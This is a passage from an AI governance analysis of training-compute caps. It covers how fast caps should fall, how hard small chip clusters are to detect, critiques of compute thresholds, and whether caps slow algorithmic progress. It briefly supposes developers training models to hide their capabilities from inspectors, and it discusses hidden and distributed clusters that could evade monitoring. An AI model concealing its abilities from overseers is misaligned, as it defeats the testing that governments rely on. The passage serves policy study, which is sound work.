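The danger of a fixed schedule is easy to calculate. If the cap falls by a factor of r each year while efficiency really grows by a factor of g, then after t years the cap is wrong by a factor of

(g / r)^t.

The cap is too loose if the result is above 1 and too strict if it is below 1. The last two rows of the table use Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress per year and the ends of its 80 percent interval, twofold and fiftyfold.

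| Cap falls each year by | True yearly progress | Error after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 times too loose | 8 times too loose | 32 times too loose |
| 6 | 3 | 2 times too strict | 8 times too strict | 32 times too strict |
| 10 | 50 | 5 times too loose | 125 times too loose | 3,125 times too loose |
| 10 | 2 | 5 times too strict | 125 times too strict | 3,125 times too strict |

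If governments divided Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP by three each year, it would fall to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP after five years. But if algorithmic efficiency actually grew sixfold a year, a training run at that lower cap would produce a model that would have needed 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP at the start. The cap would be 243 times lower and still permit far more capable models than governments intended.

In the reverse case, the cap falls sixfold a year to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP while efficiency grows only threefold a year. The best lawful run would produce a model equivalent to one trained with 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP using the algorithms available at the start. That is a little less compute than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Developers could keep using their older models, but they could not lawfully train new ones that were as good.

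These two errors are equally large, but a loose cap is harder to correct once somebody has trained a dangerous model. It may also go unnoticed for longer, because developers are likely to report a cap that is too strict and supply data to prove it, while a company that benefits from a loose cap has no reason to mention it. Both points favour lowering the cap at a rate above the central estimate. However, this would delay useful models, might weaken political support, and would bring the cap down to the smallest runs inspectors can police sooner than necessary.

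Measuring progress late is eventually less harmful than guessing it wrongly. Suppose regulators use the formula and learn the true efficiency gain exactly, but always a year late. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, their cap is always 6 times too loose. A schedule that assumes threefold growth does better at first, since its cap is only 2 times too loose after one year. But its error doubles every year and exceeds the formula's after about two years and seven months.

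Combining a schedule with measurements works better than using either alone. The regulator divides the cap by the measured efficiency gain up to a year ago, then by a further factor of 3 for the latest year, which has not yet been measured. If true progress is sixfold a year, the cap is twice as high as it should be, but the error does not grow, because each new measurement corrects the previous guess. Real measurements are much less exact, and a sudden breakthrough could still make the cap too loose for a year, so somebody would also need a power like the Director-General's to act at once. Still, this seems the most workable arrangement for a cap, because the cap falls without a vote and a bad guess does not compound for five years.

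### Models trained before a reduction

When a government lowers a trigger, existing models are a modest problem, because a developer whose model newly falls under the rules can still test it, report incidents and improve its security. A cap works by preventing training, so lowering one cannot stop the training of models that already exist.

The MIRI draft allows continued use of models that predate the agreement and relies on its cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training. That cap would have stopped DeepSeek from turning V3 into R1 the way it did, since the additional training seems to have needed several times that amount. The cap still allows smaller improvements, which can matter a good deal if Heim and Koessler's figures are right.

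Any later reduction of the cap on new models would also have to lower the limit on further training. Suppose algorithms have become ten times as efficient, and the Executive Council lowers the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. A company that lawfully trained a model with 10^24 FLOP before the change can still use it. If the limit on further training stayed at 10^23 FLOP, the company could add as much compute to its old model as a competitor may use to train a whole new one. Lowering both by the same factor would put the limit on further training at 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft's monitoring now starts.

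Aguirre's accounting rule leads to a harsher result, because a model's total always includes the compute used to train its original or teacher model. If his agency lowered the cap from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP, a model trained lawfully with 8 × 10^26 would already be over the new cap. The company could not lawfully fine-tune it, even to correct a dangerous behaviour, and nobody could lawfully distil it into a smaller model. An exemption for safety fixes would be sensible, but inspectors would have to distinguish those fixes from improvements to the model.

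Aguirre's proposal, in its appendixes, would also prohibit the deployment of any model trained above the cap. If the cap were lowered, this rule would take out of service models that were legal when their developers built them. Companies that have spent billions on such models would fight every reduction, and their customers might join them. Governments also could not enforce the ban on models whose parameters are free to download. MIRI's approach of leaving old models in use and restricting their improvement is easier to carry out, but it leaves the most capable existing models permanently above the cap.

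### Training before the deadline

A company that knows the cap will fall has a reason to train its largest model first, and the strength of that reason depends mainly on the size of each cut. Suppose the cap falls sixfold every January. A run in late December can use nearly a year's worth of new methods under the old limit, while a run in early January may use only a sixth as much compute. Developers would crowd their largest runs into December, when the cap restricted them least, and the regulator would see a burst of models. If the cap fell by the same yearly factor in monthly steps, each cut would be only 14 percent, and few companies would change their plans for that.

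Lowering the cap in small steps creates another difficulty, because large runs take months and the cap can fall before they finish. A cap that shrinks sixfold a year falls by 45 percent over a four-month run. If the cap on the starting date applies, companies will start runs early and try to slip in better methods along the way. The MIRI draft would make this harder, since inspectors approve the training code in advance, along with a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run. Applying the cap on the finishing date removes the advantage of starting early, but it is fair only if the company knows the future cap when it starts, as it would under a schedule but not under an expert panel.

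The rush to train before a cut also depends on whether existing models stay legal. If they do, a company that trains just before the cut keeps an advantage that its competitors cannot lawfully match until methods improve enough. If a lower cap takes existing models out of service, as it seems to under Aguirre's rule, a company gains less by rushing, because the next cut could take its new model out of service too.

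An emergency reduction has to take effect without notice, or companies will rush to start the training it is meant to stop. The MIRI draft lets the Director-General make a reduction this way. Aguirre's plan avoids a similar rush at the beginning. Before negotiating with other countries, the American government would tell companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP.

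## When would lowering the cap stop working, and what could replace it?

A cap works only if inspectors can detect violations. They can look for chips, buildings and power lines, so the smallest training run they can police depends on the smallest group of chips they can find. Barnett argues that for a limit to be effective, training an advanced model must require a large cluster that governments monitor, and the models developers can train below the cap must not be dangerous. Better algorithms undermine both conditions. Lowering the cap can restore the second condition but not the first.

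### What sixteen chips can do

The MIRI draft agreement allows up to 16 H100s, or chips of equal capacity, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate what such a cluster could do if its owner used 8-bit numbers and kept the chips at half their rated speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and twice as many 8-bit ones. At half speed, each chip therefore manages 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and sixteen manage 1.58 × 10^16. Reaching 10^22 FLOP takes

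10^22 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

The owner of an unmonitored cluster can reach the level at which the draft starts to require approval in a week. Reaching the cap of 10^24 FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or two years, which is "somewhat impractical".

A hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would remove this margin. That would take about 4.2 years if efficiency grows threefold a year, 2.6 years at sixfold and 1.1 years at sixtyfold. One week on the same sixteen chips would then produce a model as good as two years of training did at the start, and a two-year run would match what 10^26 FLOP could do at the start. Only two models had passed 10^26 FLOP in Kumar and Manning's 2025 count.

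The same figures give a rough lower limit for any cap. If no secret run would last more than a year, sixteen unmonitored chips can perform at most about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Honest developers would obey a lower cap, but someone with a hidden cluster could ignore it.

The MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP is initially only twice this limit. If regulators lowered the cap just fast enough to hold capability constant, it would reach the limit in about eight months at threefold yearly progress, five months at sixfold and two months at sixtyfold. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would take about seven, four and two years at those same rates, assuming the same rule for unmonitored chips.

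Governments could also lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters. Scher and colleagues suggest that a limit of 8 H100s might become necessary. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, halving the limit from 16 H100s to 8 makes up for less than eight months of progress. To keep pace, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds every year, which would take it from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. Ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

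### How small a cluster can inspectors find?

The table gives Scher and colleagues' judgments about clusters of different sizes and their timetable for registering those clusters once an agreement takes effect. For a training run that needs 100,000 H100s today, the last column shows how many years would pass, at each of the three rates of progress, before a cluster of each size could produce an equally good model in the same time.

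| H100-equivalents | How hard to find | All larger clusters registered by | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Years until it can replace 100,000 (at 3×, 6×, 60× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Day 1 | 2.8 hours | 0 |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 2.1, 1.3, 0.6 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Day 10 | 12 days | 4.2, 2.6, 1.1 |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult below this size | Day 100 | 117 days | 6.3, 3.9, 1.7 |
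| 16 | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 | 2 years | 8.0, 4.9, 2.1 |
| 1 | No attempt planned | Never | 32 years | 10.5, 6.4, 2.8 |

Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts even before cooling, and the transmission lines that supply that much power are visible in satellite images. Data centres with more than 10,000 chips usually also have substations and give off a distinctive amount of heat. But sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful home charger for an electric car.

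To find small clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, informants and searches of suspected sites. Smuggling makes sales records less reliable. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and even 100,000 would be enough for 6,250 clusters of sixteen. Nobody has attempted a search on this scale, so their ratings are informed guesses. They cite the 1963 test ban treaty as a precedent for leaving out what inspectors can't detect, since it allowed underground nuclear tests for that reason.

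A developer might also spread one training run over many small clusters connected through the internet. Sixty-three clusters of sixteen H100s have about 1,000 chips in total, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days if slow connections did not hold them back. The MIRI draft would treat them as one cluster, because it counts chips that work together even when they are in different places. But an inspector at any one site would find only a permitted number of chips. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled adversary could perhaps disguise that traffic.

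### Progress that governments cannot undo

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. He considers four reversible, including a refusal by states to accept inspections, and six difficult to reverse, including losing track of existing chips. He rates the other five, including continued algorithmic progress, as "almost impossible" to reverse. A government that finds a hidden data centre can lock up the chips, but it can't make researchers forget a method they have already published.

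Barnett argues that controlling AI through compute will probably become infeasible at some point if progress continues. His example is a world where one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could substantially speed up AI research or that somebody could modify into something harmful. On that definition, control could fail well before a home computer could train a model that could directly cause a disaster.

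He doesn't estimate when this will happen, and he argues that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them now, even if they don't yet want a cap. He also thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research.

The ratings are Barnett's judgments, and he offers no data on how often governments have reversed comparable changes. His ordering still seems right for algorithms. Whether a single chip will ever be enough for a dangerous model depends on how little computation such a model needs.

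### Is there a floor?

A cap could eventually stop falling if even the best possible training method needed a great deal of compute. The human brain offers one way to estimate this minimum. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) that all the learning in a human lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP.

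Forethought's note doesn't derive the figure, but a brain performing 10^15 operations a second would reach it in about 30 years. Neurons don't perform floating-point operations, so any such conversion is uncertain. If the rate were a hundred times higher or lower, the lifetime total would be too.

The brain may also be a misleading comparison because evolution shaped it over hundreds of millions of years, and the lifetime figure includes none of that. This omission may be appropriate for a training cap, however, since Aguirre's accounting rule also leaves out failed experiments.

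Forethought argues that software could learn much more efficiently than the brain. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. Brains must also meet biological constraints, and they evolved by blind trial and error. Forethought cites an estimate that better data and algorithms could together cut the compute needed by another factor of 10^4 to 10^10, which would put the minimum between 10^14 and 10^20 FLOP. At the speed assumed above, one H100 performs 10^14 operations in a tenth of a second and 10^20 in 28 hours.

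Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten after AI becomes able to automate AI research. According to a summary of the paper, the calculation starts from a model trained with 10^28 FLOP, so the minimum compute needed to train an equally capable model would be between 10^12 and 10^22 FLOP.

The estimates span ten powers of ten, mostly because so little is known. Forethought calls the shorter piece a rough research note and says it has less confidence than usual in the conclusions. A LessWrong commenter objected that the longer paper's elaborate mathematics looks much more rigorous than the evidence behind it. The paper lists ways software might learn better than people and estimates how much compute each would save, but nobody has built a system that comes close to these limits. Gundlach and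 colleagues' experiments also suggest that the largest recent improvements save little compute in very small runs, so progress could slow long before a run shrinks to 10^14 FLOP.

Even if no method ever learns more efficiently than the brain and the lifetime figure is right, training a system that learns as well as a person would take only 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft permits a run of that size with approval, and 100 H100s could complete it in about four months. Sixteen unmonitored chips can do half that computation in a year. To protect a cap, a floor on training compute would have to be well above the brain estimate, and there is no good evidence that such a floor exists.

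### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

Some researchers think compute is already too poor a measure to regulate by. The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. She points to small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 percent in two years.

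Comparing parameter counts exaggerates the difference, because developers often train small models on far more text. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists an estimate of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon. Llama-3 8B has 22 times fewer parameters than Falcon but used only about five times less compute. That is a substantial saving, but it does not show that compute has stopped mattering.

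Hooker's argument that a model's abilities are hard to predict from its training compute is more persuasive. As compute grows, practical abilities often improve much less smoothly than text prediction does, although coding ability has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Many published forecasts also rely on fewer than a hundred models, because each data point requires training another model. Lawmakers therefore have little basis for choosing a threshold of 10^25 operations over 10^26, and Hooker notes that none of them had justified the choice.

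She also finds many gaps in how laws count operations. It may be unclear, for instance, whether a developer must add up the compute of several models that work together. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded that threshold sixfold without clearly posing a greater risk than earlier models. A training threshold also does not count extra computation used when a model runs, which can make the model more capable.

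Regulators can fix some of these problems with better accounting rules. Hooker's 2024 complaint that the thresholds covered almost none of the models in use no longer applies to the European threshold. Her point about prediction still holds, and it is a bigger problem for a cap than for a trigger.

A compute cap can also miss specialised models, because they can perform well at a small size. Gupta and colleagues compare two systems that outline objects in pictures. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scores 81.7 on a standard test, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scores 73.4. A small model built for a dangerous purpose, such as designing toxins, could also outperform larger ones. A cap aimed at general AI would miss it, although stopping narrow tools is not the cap's main purpose.

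Hooker proposes that regulators replace the fixed threshold with a ranking and examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year. The ranking would use an index that combines compute with tests for the particular risks that worry regulators. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60 percent of median income and so moves as incomes change. Auditors would have a steady supply of models to examine, and regulators would never have to set a new number.

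A threshold that covers the top 5 percent of models can't be the basis for a ban, because some models will always be in the top 5 percent. The ban would remove the best models even if every model were harmless, and it would still permit 95 percent of models if all of them were dangerous.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism but think critics misunderstand what the thresholds are for. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes a system in which compute determines which models a developer must test for dangerous abilities, and only the test results can lead to restrictions.

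The alternative would be to test every new model. Transformer argues that start-ups could not afford this and that thousands of tests would go to models that obviously pose no danger. Heim and Koessler defend the use of compute on similar grounds, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends it mainly as an initial measure for choosing which models to evaluate.

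This is a good defence of using compute as a trigger, but not as a cap, because in the two-stage system compute never determines whether a developer may train a model. Transformer deliberately leaves aside whether thresholds should eventually fall as dangerous abilities spread to smaller models.

The article also dismisses secret training because hardly any company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That may be true of today's largest models, but as the cost of matching them falls, many more people could afford to train one in secret. If a run costs $300 million now and the compute it needs falls threefold a year, the same result will cost about $1.2 million after five years, even if chips get no cheaper.

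Transformer suggests that a law could catch capable models below the threshold by also covering any model with abilities similar to those of models above it. The article calls this "a bit of a fudge". Like the European Commission's power to designate individual models, it works only if somebody notices the model.

### Limits on capabilities

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than compute does, and companies already use them. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define capability levels at which the company must strengthen its security and deployment controls.

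A company can apply such a rule because it can test a model it already has. A ban on training has to work before the model exists. Under a capability limit, as under a cap in effective compute, a developer might not discover that it had broken the law until after it had trained the forbidden model. Deleting the model might not solve the problem. Barnett notes that ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips, and that the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

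Capability tests could still support two narrower prohibitions. A government could forbid the release or use of any model that fails a test, whatever its training compute. Inspectors could also test a model repeatedly during training and stop the run if a dangerous ability began to appear. The second prohibition comes closest to a real cap on capabilities, but an ability might emerge suddenly between two tests, or only after further training. Developers might also teach a model to hide what it can do. And inspectors can test only the models they know about, so a capability limit, like a compute limit, fails once dangerous training fits on a cluster they can't find.

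If frontier AI is defined relative to the best current models, nobody has to adjust a number as algorithms improve, which suits a duty to test new models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) takes this approach, defining frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of benchmarks. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, instead wants Congress to have a government centre develop a dynamic definition based on capabilities that are relevant to the risks.

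A rule that covers only models near the state of the art would work badly as the basis for a ban. Suppose a leading model gains the ability to help people make a biological weapon, and two years later a small developer reproduces that ability with far less compute. By then the state of the art has advanced, so the new model doesn't count as frontier AI. A ban would have to describe the dangerous ability itself, such as guiding a novice through each step of making a pathogen, and apply to every model that has it.

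### Rules for large developers

Laws on frontier AI could also cover large developers instead of particular models or uses, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that corporations are more stable to regulate, because the frontier moves so quickly that any definition of a frontier model soon becomes outdated.

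As algorithms improve, thresholds based on a developer's total spending should work better than compute thresholds. A leading laboratory that learns to train a model at a tenth of the cost will probably spend the savings on a better model, so its research budget will stay above the threshold. A spending threshold would also cover models the company uses only internally, and capability gains from better data or longer reasoning. California already applies its strictest duties only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

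Transformer objects that spending and user numbers track a model's performance even less closely than compute does, and that regulators can often measure them only after release. The second objection is fair for users and revenue, but a company knows its research budget in advance. A more serious weakness is that these thresholds miss small developers. A state laboratory or a new start-up may have no revenue, and better algorithms make it steadily cheaper for such groups to reproduce what the large companies did a few years earlier.

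For the same reason, it makes no sense to base a prohibition on company size. A model that is too dangerous for a company with $500 million in revenue to train is also too dangerous for one with $50 million. Size can only be a basis for assigning duties, such as testing models, protecting them from theft and reporting incidents.

A government could instead forbid any training run that costs more than a certain amount. This limit would apply to everyone, but it would become outdated faster than a cap in FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the performance per dollar of chips doubles every two years, the capability that a fixed budget buys grows by a factor of about 4.2 (3 × 1.4) each year.

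Requiring permission, as the MIRI draft does for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, is a more promising basis for a prohibition. Inspectors can consider the code, the data and the size of the run together, and they must reject any method that is not on an approved list. They could stop a small run that used an unusually efficient new technique, whereas a FLOP cap could stop it only if the cap were low enough to stop ordinary runs too. But this works only if developers ask for permission, and someone with sixteen hidden chips could start training without it.

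## Would a compute cap slow algorithmic progress by itself?

All the published rates of algorithmic progress come from years without a cap on compute, and a cap could change the rate in either direction. Researchers test new methods by training models with them, so a cap that ruled out large experiments might slow discovery. But a laboratory would still have its chips, money and staff, and might use more of them to improve efficiency if it could not use them for training runs above the cap.

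Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while final training runs took only 10 percent. A limit on a laboratory's chips, or on its total monthly compute, would therefore directly restrict experiments. The caps that Aguirre and MIRI propose apply to the compute behind a single model or training run, so they leave much more room for experiments.

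Aguirre's accounting rule in *Keep the Future Human* leaves the most compute for experiments, because it does not count discarded trials. If a laboratory divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024 and trained a final model with 10^27 FLOP, it would use another 9 × 10^27 FLOP on experiments. Most of that would probably not count toward the cap, as long as no single experiment exceeded it.

### Thirty-six innovations

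*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence that a cap would do little to slow research. Barnett listed 36 pre-training methods that developers used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they built on. He chose these models because they were among the best open models at their release and their developers had described the training in detail.

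For each method, Barnett estimated the compute used for every model trained in the paper that introduced it, including the comparison runs, and added up the results. He also recorded the combined speed of the hardware where he could. The table gives some of his totals, with the time that eight H100s would need for the same work at full speed.

| Innovation | Year | What it does | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s |
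|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Builds tokens from common sequences of letters | 9 × 10^18 | 19 minutes |
| Transformer | 2017 | Replaces recurrent networks | 4 × 10^19 | 1.4 hours |
| Line-level deduplication | 2019 | Removes repeated text from training data | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4 days |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Does the same mathematics while moving less data around the chip | 6.2 × 10^20 | 22 hours |
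| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | Divides compute between parameters and data | 1.05 × 10^23 | 5 months |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | Uses only part of the network for each token | 1.2 × 10^23 | 6 months |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | 18 months |

Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no computation, mostly because they rearrange calculations without changing the result. A short test is enough to check such a method, although the test may require many chips. ZeRO, which divides the memory needed for training among many chips, used negligible compute, but on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

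Excluding those nine, the compute behind an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Performance per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have fitted under various limits. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

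The proposed caps are much looser than the limits he tested. Even the runs for multi-token prediction, the entry that used the most compute, totaled less than MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. Twenty-four of the 36 entries used less than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval. If the trend continues, the median innovation that needs more than negligible compute will take about 10^24 FLOP by 2028. But that total covers many training runs, and the MIRI cap applies to each one separately.

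Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, the earlier work behind each paper and later tests at larger scale, so they understate the compute researchers used. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would waste less of it. They could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

The result for eight H100s is less reliable than the result for total compute, because Barnett lists a hardware speed for only 23 of the innovations and for only 2 of the 12 that used the most compute. Some of the other 10 would have taken a long time on eight chips.

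### What the expensive half contributed

Counting innovations gives a minor change to a training recipe the same weight as the transformer. Barnett did not measure how much compute each innovation saved and leaves that to future work.

Thirteen of the 36 innovations on the list hardly matter for a cap in FLOP, because they do the same mathematics in a way that suits the hardware better. They save time and money, but a developer who adopts them still needs about as many operations to train the same model. Most of these 13 took little compute to develop, so including them makes the list as a whole look less compute-intensive. Eighteen of the 36 innovations took less than 10^21 FLOP to develop, compared with only seven of the 23 that change the training itself. Twelve of those 23 took less than 10^22 FLOP.

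However, those seven include the transformer, which seems to have saved more compute than all the other innovations combined. Measured in doublings, it supplied 72 percent of the efficiency gain that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reconstructs for a typical notable model of 2023. The experiments behind it took 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The Chinchilla scaling law supplied another 16 percent and took about 2,600 times as much compute to develop. A limit of 10^21 FLOP would therefore have allowed the transformer experiments but ruled out the Chinchilla study, at least as DeepMind ran it.

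Even the Chinchilla result might have been possible with less compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work which found that OpenAI's earlier advice was mistaken because OpenAI used small test models, left some parameters out of its count and chose a
poor warm-up period at the start of training. A careful team could perhaps have found at least the last two errors without using 10^23 FLOP.

Better data may be the largest gap in Barnett's list. Only four of the 36 entries concern data or tokenization. Patel and Han, who attribute most of the recent progress in pre-training to data, ran experiments so small that no proposed cap would have prevented them. The original paper on finishing training with especially good text used more compute, 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP.

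Gundlach and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Barnett. They argue that compute limits may slow algorithmic progress substantially, because the largest gains depend on scale. Researchers limited to small training runs could reject a method as important as the transformer. This is a serious concern if the cap is far below current practice. But a developer who obeys the cap can't benefit from a method that helps only above it, so failing to discover that method would not slow progress under the cap.

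Cunningham and colleagues set out the disagreement in a simple equation, as an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min takes the smaller of the two. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows. In such a world, a cap would eventually stop progress altogether.

They also suggest another explanation for this history. Laboratories may have found methods that favour large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past data cannot show which explanation is right, because compute grew throughout the period. Laboratories seem likely to change their focus at least partly, since a company that cannot use more compute than its competitors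 has few other ways to build a better model.

### Can researchers replace compute?

If skilled people can make up for running fewer experiments by designing better ones, a shortage of compute will slow progress less. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, researchers and compute can largely replace each other. When it is below 1, progress requires both, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

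Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their main equation is

ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant,

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a firm increases its compute per employee by about σ percent. Fitting this to 27 yearly observations gives σ = 2.58, which means that compute and researchers replace each other easily.

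Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. This version divides research compute by the compute of a full training run, so the same amount of research compute allows fewer experiments as models grow. The estimate becomes −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

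The two versions disagree because the price of compute and the price of a large experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and firms bought so much more of it that it took up a larger share of their research spending. That looks like firms replacing people with compute. But the size of the largest training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so an experiment near the frontier became more expensive relative to a researcher's wages. Firms still devoted a growing share of their spending to such experiments, which suggests they could not do without them.

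We cannot tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm always used one third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumed ratio also looks very different from the estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's compute went to experiments, although the two figures may define research differently. The first estimate is also fragile, because it falls to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculate the price of compute differently.

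Even if the second version is right, a cap on training runs might not leave researchers short of compute. The largest models would stop growing, so the compute needed for a nearly full-size experiment would stop rising. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. A laboratory whose research compute grew at that rate could run 36 times as many full-size experiments after three years. To create the shortage that Whitfill and Wu describe, governments would have to limit the total compute available for research as well as the size of each run.

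### What happens when a cap is lifted?

Some critics of a pause in AI development worry that progress would jump when the pause ended. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* suggests defining a compute overhang as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. A cap could create such an overhang. If the cap ended suddenly, developers could apply years of improvements in chips and methods at once, and society would have less time to adjust than if progress had been steady.

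The size of the step depends on how regulators have managed the cap. Under a fixed cap of 10^27 FLOP, developers use most better methods as soon as they appear, so the gains that accumulate are the ability to train at a larger scale and any methods that help only in larger runs. If the performance per dollar of chips doubles every two years, the same budget buys about 5.7 times as much compute after five years.

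By contrast, a cap that is lowered in step with algorithmic progress also holds back the efficiency gains. The more a cap limits capability, the larger the possible jump when it is relaxed or removed. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, restoring the original cap of 10^27 FLOP after five years would allow an immediate 243-fold increase in effective compute. If the cap were removed instead, a developer who had previously spent enough to reach 10^27 FLOP could use the cheaper chips to increase effective compute nearly 1,400-fold on the same budget.

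It is uncertain whether a laboratory could use all of this immediately. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers whether laboratories would catch up after a pause to where they would have been without it, or only resume progress at the old rate. It expects an outcome between the two. One of its test questions is how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if trained in 2018. The weaker the 2018 model would have been, the more a laboratory gains by waiting for better methods before training at that scale.

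The forum post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that a pause holds back several things, including hardware production and the number of people entering the field. A sharp jump would be more plausible if a pause held back only one of these. The post also cites a recent shortage of AI chips as strong evidence that ending a pause would not remove every bottleneck.

A comment under *Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that a real pause would most likely limit only the largest training runs. Chip makers would keep improving their products, and hobbyists and companies would keep making smaller models more efficient. The commenter estimates that a billion dollars could buy 64 times as much compute after three years. That seems far too high, since doubling every two years gives less than a threefold gain, but the commenter is right that chips and smaller models would keep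 improving under a cap.

History offers little guidance. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) answers no. A reader objected on the AI Impacts blog that most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas AI may depend on compute, which keeps getting cheaper. If so, the lack of precedents is only weak evidence that AI would show no overhang either.

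Governments could reduce the danger by raising the cap in small steps and testing models after each one. But a country that withdrew from the treaty would have no reason to go slowly, so an overhang makes it more dangerous for a treaty to collapse than to end as planned.

### When AI systems do the research

A cap on training does not stop a laboratory from running its existing models, some of which can now do part of the algorithmic research. The laboratory can run automated researchers on the chips that it cannot use for a larger training run.

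AI companies report rapid growth in this kind of work, but nearly all the figures are their own. Cunningham and colleagues collect several from Anthropic. Its staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, made them about four times as productive. Lines of code added per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026, Mythos Preview's research decisions beat those of human researchers in 64 percent of comparisons, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and people often overestimate how much a tool helps them.

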